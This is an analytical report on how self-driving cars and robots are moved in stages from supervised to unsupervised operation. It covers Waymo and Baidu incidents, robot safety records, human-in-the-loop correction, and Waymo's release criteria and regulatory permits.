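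The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pickup and drop-off hours until it had a better fix. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo kept operating. The request amounted to a temporary reduction in the operational design domain, similar to Waymo's storm suspensions in San Francisco. Pausing at those hours would have removed the risk from Waymo's cars while its engineers worked on the software.

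Waymo argued for continuing on the grounds that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports a statement to this effect from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, and adds that none of the roughly two dozen incidents by then involved a collision. Human drivers also break this law, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. But to support its claim, Waymo would need violation rates per encounter with a stopped bus for both its own cars and human drivers. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't avoid the remaining risk by pausing for a few hours a day.

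The NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It has not yet named a probable cause. When the inquiry opened in January, Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report was likely to take 12 to 24 months. At one software update every few weeks, Waymo could change its cars many times before the report appears.

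### A power cut in San Francisco

Some failures involve many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, some with passengers aboard.

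Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

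The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the software can usually handle a dark junction, but Waymo's figure counts only the successes. If 99% of attempts succeeded, about 70 failed, enough to cause serious trouble on already jammed streets.

A developer can't discover a backlog of requests by repeatedly testing one car at one dark junction, but could discover it by simulating the whole fleet, because the causes were all known in advance.

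During the blackout, Waymo paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later began updating the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce unnecessary requests in the next blackout, but other events, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure, could cause a similar surge.

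### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

A more serious stoppage followed three months later in Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu runs its largest robotaxi service, Apollo Go. The city had more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. By then Baidu's fleet had driven more than 190 million kilometres across all its cities with no safety operator aboard.

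On 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

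Remote support worked badly for at least some passengers. FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site, quotes one whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. A commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) reports that a passenger stuck on an elevated road got no effective help through either the emergency button or the car's phone. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, but the police statement mentions no collisions and reports that nobody was hurt.

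The police blamed a system failure. According to iFeng, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened. This fits what the agent told the passenger, but Baidu had not confirmed it. FintecDaily reports that by September the company had still not published the cause or described what it had fixed, so it is impossible to judge whether a particular test would have found the fault. If iFeng is right, testers could have seen how the cars behaved by disconnecting a few on a closed course, and the effect on the city by disconnecting a whole simulated fleet.

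The stoppage also shows why an average failure rate can be misleading. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on one evening in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, one car stalls on a typical evening, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If they share a cause, there may be no stalls on 99 evenings and 100 on the hundredth. The average is one per evening in both cases, but only the shared failure can block a city's main roads. Wang similarly argues in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that system-wide failures may be harder for these companies to deal with than isolated accidents.

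Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. China's government then stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The halt in licensing also stopped Baidu's competitors from expanding. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond safely on its own when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

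FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go cars returned in August to some outer districts of Wuhan, where the roads are simpler. Some users completed rides, while others waited a long time without getting a car. Like Uber after Tempe, Baidu had gone back to an earlier stage of its rollout. Because no cause has been published, outsiders can't tell whether simpler roads make the failure less likely. If the cars lost their connection, for example, simpler roads would reduce the disruption but wouldn't prevent the connection from failing again.

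### Familiar hazards and weak backups

Most of these hazards were familiar, such as pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, stopped school buses, traffic lights without power and failed mobile connections. Only the Cruise accident began with something unusual, and even there the dragging came from a general rule about what to do after a collision. These cases suggest that developers could prevent some serious failures without first discovering new kinds of hazard. They don't rule out a heavy tail of rare hazards, because journalists and investigators notice an error more readily when the correct behavior is obvious.

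In each case, the backup also failed or made things worse. Uber relied on an operator it rarely checked, and Waymo's car followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. Stopping, the usual last resort, isn't always safe. The Waymo and Baidu cars caused trouble by stopping in traffic, although the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. Developers therefore need to test the backup as thoroughly as the driving, including with tired operators, wrong answers and many simultaneous requests for help.

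None of these cases shows how often such failures happen. Waymo's two dozen violations in Austin would be a 1% failure rate if its cars had encountered stopped buses 2,400 times, but 0.01% if they had encountered them 240,000 times. The number of known cases also depends on whether violations are recorded. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film drivers who ignore its stop arms. A district without such cameras might report no violations even if robotaxis there perform just as badly.

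Accident reports also leave out the crashes that people or software prevented. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None of the recorded incidents showed the fault that killed Herzberg. If an attentive operator had braked for another jaywalker a week earlier, the only evidence would have been a takeover in the log.

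## Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes

Robot developers, like self-driving car developers, start with a supervised machine in a restricted place and then loosen the restrictions. People can check a self-driving car rollout using permits, crash reports and the record of human drivers on the same streets. Little comparable evidence exists for robots, so it is much harder to tell whether one stage justifies the next.

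### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Nuro needed a permit from California before it could remove the operator from its cars. No US agency issues a similar permit for running a warehouse robot unsupervised. Employers have a general duty to keep their workplaces safe, and manufacturers follow technical standards. In the European Union, a robot needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules, but the mark does not cover the robot's use in a particular setting, such as a hospital ward at night.

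There is no good human benchmark either. Workplace statistics record how often warehouse staff get hurt, but not how often a person hurts a colleague per 1,000 hours of carrying boxes. So even if a developer publishes a robot's accident rate, nobody can tell whether it is lower than a person's.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that follow open-ended instructions across many tasks and settings. Such a robot might leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia because someone asked it to clean the kitchen. Neither mistake involves a collision or excessive force, which robot safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent. The harm can also come long after the movement, so a supervisor who watches the robot put down the blanket may log a successful run an hour before the fire starts.

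Unlike a self-driving car, which should avoid touching anyone, a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch and push them. Counting contacts is therefore useless, and the robot's developer has to measure how much force it uses and whether the person was in pain. *ARC*, a governance proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, would require live supervision whenever a robot physically assists someone. Health staff would remain responsible for clinical actions and could use the robot as an instrument at most.

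### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints and cut its power, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. Agility Robotics makes a two-legged robot called Digit, which carries containers in warehouses and factories. "They are balancing all the time — which means they could fall," its co-founder Jonathan Hurst said in an interview that Stacker reproduces.

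The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases

energy = mass × gravity × height = 129 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 joules.

This is the energy the robot would have if it ran into someone at 15 km/h. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, but that could still cause a serious injury.

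Agility's answer is a stop in two steps. The motors keep their power while the robot slows down, and lose it only afterwards, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes. Digit 5 can also sit down. Both take time, so the robot has to react while the person is still some way off:

distance needed = (person's speed + robot's speed) × reaction time + person's speed × stopping time + robot's stopping distance.

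Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, and it needs 0.3 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to stop. The gap between them shrinks by 0.78 metres while the robot reacts. While it brakes, the person walks another 2.4 metres and the robot travels 0.75 metres, so they must start about 3.9 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the robot might topple towards the person, its height adds another 1.8 metres. Someone at the next packing station may stand closer than that all day, so the robot would have to work slowly there or not at all.

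Safety standards for these robots are incomplete. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. When Agility was adding safety features to an earlier version of Digit, heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* noted that no safety standard existed for mobile robots that have to keep their balance. ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill that gap but is still in preparation, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*. Agility is helping to write it.

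Digit's safety controller meets a reliability standard, "performance level d", which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this in operation would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, about 46 times the total hours Agility's robots have worked. Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate from the circuit's design and the known failure rates of its parts. They can't calculate it this way for a learned model that has to recognise a person crouching behind a shelf.

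### Digit behind its barrier

Digit's early safeguards were simple. Agility Robotics recalls in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. At a factory of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Digit carried 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor belt behind a plexiglass barrier, because it couldn't detect people nearby. The barrier protected people as a safety operator would, but more reliably, because it didn't depend on anyone staying alert.

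In ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says that no humanoid robot in industry is yet certified to operate outside a protected area.

Agility says earlier generations of its Digit robot have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers including Amazon, Toyota and the logistics company GXO, Clubic reports. The company also says Digit 4 passed an independent assessment against US workplace safety rules on a customer's production line. At one GXO site, Digit moved over 100,000 containers with about 98% accuracy, according to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*.

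These figures don't include an injury rate. Even 65,000 hours without an injury would be little evidence of how Digit behaves among people, because a plexiglass barrier kept them out of its reach. If the other 2% of containers were errors, there were about 2,000 errors. Without the barrier, an error as minor as dropping a container could break somebody's foot.

Agility's new humanoid, Digit 5, is designed to work alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) covers its launch in September. According to techAU, the robot is meant to detect people and then move around them, stop or sit down, with a separate safety controller triggering the response if someone gets too close. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year. In *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with McKinsey, Johnson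 said that working safely around people was a hard problem and that Agility had solved it, but the public evidence so far is only a description of the design.

Digit 5 also has redesigned legs, lifts 40% more than Digit 4 and reaches higher, and Agility wants it to do many more jobs. With so many changes at once, an accident would be hard to trace to one of them. Agility could separate the changes by first running Digit 5 inside the existing barriers with its person detection switched on. If 200 people walked past in a shift and the robot detected all of them for 15 shifts, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one passer-by in 1,000. People who kneel to pick something up are harder to detect than people who walk past a barrier, so Agility would have to cover the harder cases in staged tests.

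### Moxi in hospitals

Moxi, from Diligent Robotics, is a wheeled robot with one arm that carries medicines, samples and supplies around hospitals. It doesn't lift or treat patients, and it can stop without falling over. But it already shares corridors and elevators with patients and visitors.

According to *ARC*, Diligent reports that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million deliveries. If none of these had seriously injured anyone, the rule of three would put the rate below one serious injury per 417,000 deliveries, with 95% confidence. A hospital with 100 deliveries a day would take about 11 years to make 417,000. A record without serious injuries would be much stronger evidence of safety than anything Agility has released. However, *ARC* gives only the number of deliveries, not how many people the robots bumped into or how often staff had to help.

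In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, who works at Panasonic, points out that a hospital robot can navigate a corridor well and still fail because the lifts are full or the ward has changed its routine. A system can also have few collisions but depend on an engineer who keeps restarting it. Ando proposes that developers publish the number and type of interventions, the time spent on teleoperation and the effort needed to set up each site, and write "not measured" where they have no figure.

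### NEO at home

NEO is a two-legged household robot from 1X. When the company opened orders in October 2025, it said that if NEO hadn't learned a chore, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee controlled it remotely. *ARC* lists NEO as shipping by September 2026.

NEO weighs about 30 kg, less than a quarter as much as Digit 5, so it would do less damage if it fell. But a living room has no barrier between the robot and people. Outside a booked session, the nearest supervisor is the owner, who has no training for the job, and children and pets may be closer to the robot than the owner is.

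Teleoperation also takes far more of an employee's time than answering the short requests that robotaxis send. Suppose a robot works two hours a day and needs an operator for 10% of that, or 12 minutes. An operator with seven working hours could serve 35 homes if the sessions never overlapped. If the robots learned enough to need help only 1% of the time, the same operator could serve 350. A company selling robots at a price households can afford therefore has a strong reason to turn each session into training data.

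| | Digit | Moxi | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Warehouses and factories | Hospitals | Private homes |
| Main restriction | A barrier separates it from people | It carries supplies and doesn't handle patients | The owner approves remote sessions |
| Human help | Site staff, emergency stop | Hospital staff when it gets stuck | Remote operator for unfamiliar chores |
| Published record | 65,000 hours, 100,000 containers at one site | 1.25 million deliveries | No total in *ARC* |
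| Position in late 2026 | Model for work without a barrier due in 2027 | In regular service | Shipping to customers |

Robots have more contact with people in hospitals than in warehouses, and the most in homes, but the amount of published evidence does not increase in the same order. Accidents are hardest to prevent in homes, and NEO, the home robot, has the least published evidence of the three.

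### Limiting who can use a robot model

Some companies supply the AI model and leave others to build or run the robot. They can't put up a barrier in a customer's building, but they can choose their customers. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, it let any developer use the model that plans a task, but gave the model that moves the robot only to selected partners.

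Anthropic took a similar approach in August 2026 with its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI models to operate laboratory and factory equipment, including robot arms. It began as a limited preview, developed with the research institute HHMI Janelia. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that the standard passes on each device's safety limits but can't guarantee that they are accurate or complete. In some of the partners' early trials, an expert still had to work out what had gone wrong physically.

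Early partners who can supervise robots well are unusual customers. A laboratory that knows its own equipment will notice a bad command that a small factory might let through, so a preview with few incidents is weak evidence that a general release will be safe.

### How corrections become training data

Robot models usually begin by imitating people. An operator demonstrates a task many times, and the model learns which movement goes with which camera image. But a skilled operator rarely crumples a shirt halfway through folding it, so the demonstrations contain few crumpled shirts. When the robot makes a small error, it ends up in a situation it has never seen, makes a larger error, and soon can't recover.

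A supervisor's corrections fill this gap because they start where the robot went wrong. The supervisor takes over and fixes the problem, and the developer adds the recording to the training data. These recordings are scarce. For example, 200 seconds of corrections added to 10,000 seconds of demonstrations make up only 2% of the data. Counting each correction ten times raises their share to 17%.

The developer also has to deal with the seconds before the takeover, since a model that simply imitated the whole recording would learn the mistake along with the repair. One solution is to score each action by how much closer it brings the robot to finishing:

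advantage = expected time left before the action − (time the action takes + expected time left after it).

Suppose a robot is expected to need another 60 seconds to fold a shirt. It spends 5 seconds on a bad grasp that leaves it 70 seconds from finishing, so the grasp has an advantage of −15. A person then spends 10 seconds straightening the shirt, which leaves 40 seconds of work, so the straightening has an advantage of +20.

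In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a test of this idea with its model π*0.6. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections by people who took control remotely. A second model estimated how far each attempt was from completion, and the engineers used these estimates to label actions as better or worse than expected. Human corrections always counted as good. When they deployed the robot, the engineers told the model to produce the "better" kind of action.

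On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

This is good evidence that corrections make robots more useful. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the score measures progress on the task, and a spilled coffee and a scalded customer may each count as one failure. Halving the failure rate is also slow progress if the rate starts high, since going from 10% to 0.01% takes ten halvings. The robot can also learn only from mistakes that a supervisor noticed, which would not have included the blanket on the heater.

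Retraining also changes the robot being tested, just as a software update changes a car. *ARC* would limit a robot's independence according to how it learns. A robot with frozen software, or with updates that must pass regression tests, could eventually work with little supervision. One that learns from a whole fleet would have to stay supervised unless each site approved the changes. This rule would slow the kind of learning that Physical Intelligence tested, but without something like it, a hospital would be relying on evidence about an earlier version of its robot.

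### Knowing when to ask for help

A robot that asks for help before it makes a mistake needs less supervision. But a robot that relies on a language model may not ask, because these models can be confident when they are wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed KnowNo, a method that lets a robot's developer choose how often the robot may misjudge what to do.

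In one example, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot then has to decide how many of these actions are serious candidates.

KnowNo sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to calibrate a model's confidence. Suppose the developer has 99 practice tasks with known answers and wants the right action to be among the candidates 90% of the time. For each task, it calculates

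score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right action.

It then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. When only one action passes, the robot does it. If "plastic bowl" gets 0.5 and "metal bowl" gets 0.4, both pass, and the robot asks which one to use.

The 90% success rate holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because they only lower the threshold and lead to more questions. For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates the whole sequence at once, because ten steps calibrated separately at 90% could all be right only 35% of the time.

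But the guarantee is an average over tasks like the practice ones, so 90% isn't guaranteed in a home with unusual appliances. Choosing the wrong mug and choosing the metal bowl also count as equally bad. The guarantee assumes the right action is on the list and the robot can carry it out.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to more parts of the robot. Sinha and colleagues describe systems that use a learned world model to predict hazards before the robot moves, and others that use a language model to detect anomalies as it works. A robot should ask for help more often when it encounters something unfamiliar, but it is still hard to define "unfamiliar" for a model trained on much of the internet.

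Too much caution also causes problems. If a robot makes 50 decisions a day and asks about a fifth of them, the household gets ten questions a day. People will start to answer without looking, or turn the questions off. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that too many requests can overwhelm human operators.

### When the supervisor can see into the home

A remote operator must see part of a home to answer a robot there, and that part may be a bedroom or a medicine cabinet. Sinha and colleagues recall a Roomba robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. It was a development model whose users had agreed to share data. The images reached social media through contract workers who were labelling them for training, not through a live operator or a hacker.

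When 1X opened orders for NEO, it announced that operators can't connect without the owner's approval, and that owners can mark rooms as off limits and have people in the picture blurred. These protections are sensible, but blurring works only if the software detects the person. If it misses a toddler behind a chair, the operator sees her unblurred, and the robot may not detect her either. Blurring can also hide things an operator needs to see, such as a frightened face.

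An owner's consent doesn't cover everyone else in the home. A visiting friend, a cleaner or a teenager in the household hasn't agreed to be watched through the robot, and may not know that someone is watching. A light or sound that comes on whenever someone connects to the robot would at least tell them. Consent is harder still to get in care homes, where some residents can't understand what they are agreeing to.

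For that setting, *ARC* suggests using heat and depth sensors, with ordinary video only to diagnose a fault, for a limited time and with explicit permission. It cites a 2024 study by Baselizadeh and colleagues in which heat cameras offered the best balance between usefulness and people's sense of privacy. However, a heat camera may not show a pill on the floor or the label on a bottle.

Someone who lets an operator in to deal with a jammed dishwasher may not want the recording used to train 10,000 other robots. A company should ask separately for permission to help and permission to train, and do so before the session, because deleting a video afterwards doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. If most owners refuse to allow training, the robots will learn more slowly and need operators for longer, so the company has an incentive to make refusing inconvenient.

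### Proposals for earning independence

Several proposals from 2026 describe how supervision of a robot could be reduced in stages. Zhu and Cai propose starting with simulation, followed by trials on real hardware with harmless materials. An expert then supervises a limited set of procedures, with stop conditions written down in advance. Next, testers deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings. The robot works unattended for longer or with more freedom only after these stages.

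Writing the stop conditions in advance keeps a developer from explaining away bad results and lets anyone calculate how well the conditions work. Suppose a trial has 100 runs and stops permanently if the robot drops three objects. A robot that drops 1% of objects has an 8% chance of being wrongly stopped, while one that drops 5% has an 88% chance of being stopped. A limit of two drops would stop more unreliable robots but also more reliable ones.

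*ARC* ties permission to one robot, one type of task and one site. Its example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. To work with less supervision, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours there and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A minor injury or near miss suspends the permission automatically.

The proposal describes these numbers as informed suggestions, not proven values, and a calculation shows how loosely they fit the goal. If interventions occur at random, robots of different quality would pass at these rates:

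| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing after 400 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.125 (half the limit) | 91% |
| 0.25 (exactly at the limit) | 74% |
| 0.5 (twice the limit) | 41% |
| 1 (four times the limit) | 9% |

A robot needs 1,200 hours without an intervention, not just 400, to show at 95% confidence that it meets the limit. At two four-hour shifts a day, that would take 150 days.

*ARC* also requires that, in at least 98% of cases where something goes wrong, the robot secures what it is holding, announces the problem, moves to a safe position, calls someone and then waits. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 150 such cases, all handled without a mistake. A good robot might have only a few in 400 hours, so the testers would have to stage the rest.

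van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, are concerned with robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They would treat the introduction of these robots as a social experiment, which the people in charge can change or stop. The robot would first work in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where several people can oversee it and extend its work step by step. The behavior they find acceptable there would set limits on what the robot may later learn in a private home. By selling directly to households, 1X has started in the place that van Lier and colleagues would leave until last.

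*ARC* is stricter about the final step, because it lets no evidence from an institution count towards permission for a household. That seems too strict for some faults, since a motor that overheats in a hospital will probably overheat in a kitchen. But a hospital has level floors, trained staff and no toddlers, so a robot's record there leaves out much of what could go wrong at home. A developer could reasonably carry over the evidence about the machine itself and collect new evidence about how it behaves around people.

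### What a few hundred clean runs can show

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes similar stages for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A system that a person monitors continuously could start working alone within strict limits after a long enough history without incidents, "typically hundreds of successful operations". Any safety incident would return it to an earlier stage until someone had found and fixed the cause.

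If a robot completes 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A laboratory robot that performs 50 operations a day could still fail about once every two days. Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon applies the same record to future runs. An assessor who was already 82% sure that the robot had no dangerous fault could be 95% confident of another 300 safe runs, which is six days' work.

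If 10,000 home robots each did 20 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 failures a day. To show that serious failures happen less than once per million tasks, the developer would need three million tasks without one. As with robotaxis, only a fleet already in public use could complete that many quickly.

Where the runs take place also matters. Suppose one home in ten has a glass door that the robot can't see. Three hundred runs in one home have a 90% chance of missing the problem. The developer would need to test in 29 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one such door, which would take 290 runs at ten per home.

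Hundreds of runs can be enough if a failure does little harm, as when a robot behind a barrier drops an empty box. They can also provide more assurance when the robot has a separate safeguard. *Safe-SDL* adds safeguards to the run count. Its system simulates each planned operation first, and an independent controller blocks or corrects any command that would take the equipment outside its limits. In one example, the AI plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous rise in temperature, so the system rejects the plan, and the AI proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead.

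Suppose the robot completes 300 ordinary runs without a dangerous command, and the safeguard then catches all of 300 dangerous commands that the testers stage. Each result supports a limit of about 1%. If the two fail independently, the chance that a dangerous command gets through is below

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 runs,

with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. Showing the same thing by ordinary running alone would take about 23,000 runs. The saving depends entirely on independence, which is the assumption that Butler and Finelli found so hard to verify in software. A safeguard that uses the same camera as the robot may miss the same child, so a second type of sensor is probably worth more than another few hundred clean runs.

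## How companies and regulators decide to move to the next stage

Before each new stage, someone has to decide whether the record so far, such as 300 clean runs or 300 million miles, is enough. Robot developers usually make this decision alone. Developers of self-driving cars decide first, and in some places a regulator then has to agree. Waymo has the best-documented company process. *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a Waymo paper, states that no other self-driving company had published as much detail about how it judges that a car is ready.

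### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic method. Waymo decides separately whether to approve each combination of software, vehicle and operational design domain, so approval for quiet streets with a 25 mph limit doesn't carry over to faster roads. Reviewers assess the hardware, the driving and fleet operations, including the remote staff. Their reviews are most detailed before Waymo removes the safety operator. Waymo then starts with a few cars in a small area and expands if the system performs as expected, an approach the paper calls "purposeful gradualism".

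*Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) presented Waymo's safety case for this method. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes one part of it, a separate assessment of how far the case itself should be trusted. This is a sensible precaution because a small chance that a safety case is wrong can account for nearly all of the risk. But Waymo carries out this assessment itself.

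The most specific account is *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo judges |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement |
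| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
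| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known software bug |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after repairs |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service for new hazards |

The list covers most of the failures in Waymo's record. Stalling in a blackout falls under impeded progress, and passing a stopped school bus falls under rules of the road. For the traffic laws it considers most important, Waymo may compare the car's success rate per encounter with a target. The dispute over school buses lacked a figure of this kind.

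Three levels of staff at Waymo take part in the decision. Each criterion has an owner, who recommends a target and reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board of executives then approves or rejects the release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. However, the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

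The board also decides how the release goes out. It can leave difficult conditions such as dense fog out of the operational design domain, send the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or divide the miles unevenly between cities. The mileage cap works because

expected serious crashes = serious crashes per mile × miles allowed.

If reviewers think a new release could cause as many as 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, and they will accept an expected total of 0.5 such crashes, the cap is 5 million miles. This calculation is similar to Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon, but Favarò and colleagues don't explain how Waymo calculates its caps.

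They don't give the targets either. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but the paper doesn't specify how much better the cars have to be. One criterion has the placeholder "X%" instead of a number. The paper's reason is that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. That explains why there is no common standard, but it wouldn't prevent Waymo from publishing its own.

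The triggers for a step back are also qualitative. Webb and colleagues report that engineers are on call at all hours and can take all or part of the fleet off the road. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, and reviewers weigh the twelve results together. Favarò and colleagues say single events have blocked releases and led to restrictions on cars already in service, but they don't say which events.

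Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, which starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads and divides it into five narrower claims: that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's safety case instead has a branch for each of the twelve criteria, so it follows the company's tests more closely. Aurora's version makes it easier to check whether an argument is missing, such as one about failed sensors. But a published structure doesn't show how strong the evidence for each claim is.

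BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how the company released a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the person at the wheel looks away. The paper includes example calculations but warns that some of the numbers are unrealistic.

### Safety cases under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating self-driving vehicles, written by Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, which Koopman and Wagner founded. It calls for a safety case from the developer but doesn't prescribe a design method.

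A developer might claim that its car is acceptably safe on freeways. That claim depends on narrower ones, including that the car stays out of lanes closed for roadworks. To support this narrower claim, the developer might argue that the car recognises cones and signs, plans a path around them and slows down when its confidence is low. The evidence would come from track tests, simulations and supervised driving.

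The developer also has to check whether the claim remains true once the cars are in service. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) makes this point about safety targets for the whole system, such as a crash rate, and targets for particular scenarios. For both, the developer has to set the target, show that the car meets it and then keep checking. Developers do this checking with safety performance indicators. Here is one for the roadworks claim, with invented numbers.

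| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters with freeway roadworks |
| Threshold | Three incursions within 60,000 encounters |
| Observed breach | A third car drives into a closed lane after 52,000 encounters |
| Required response | Stop driverless freeway trips, find the cause, and review every other claim that relies on the same software |

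The breach counts even if nobody has been hurt and the overall crash rate is excellent.

The threshold is a compromise. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the fleet would average 0.6 incursions in 60,000 encounters, so a single incursion could easily be bad luck. The next table compares that rate with one ten times higher.

| Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the worse car |
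|---|---|---|
| 1 incursion | 45% | 99.8% |
| 2 incursions | 12% | 98% |
| 3 incursions | 2% | 94% |

Waiting for the third incursion avoids most false alarms, but it exposes road workers to danger three times before the company has to act. A better plan might be to investigate the first incursion immediately and restrict the cars after the second.

Restoring service is harder. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 encounters without an incursion to show that the repaired car meets the original claim. Because the cars are off the freeway, the developer would have to rely on staged tests and supervised driving, and perhaps accept a weaker claim at first.

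### California's permit stages

In California, a company can't operate a car in self-driving mode on public roads without the state's permission. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finished a major revision of its rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three successive steps, each with a minimum driving distance: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and commercial deployment.

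| Before a company can | Car or other light vehicle | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Begin driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
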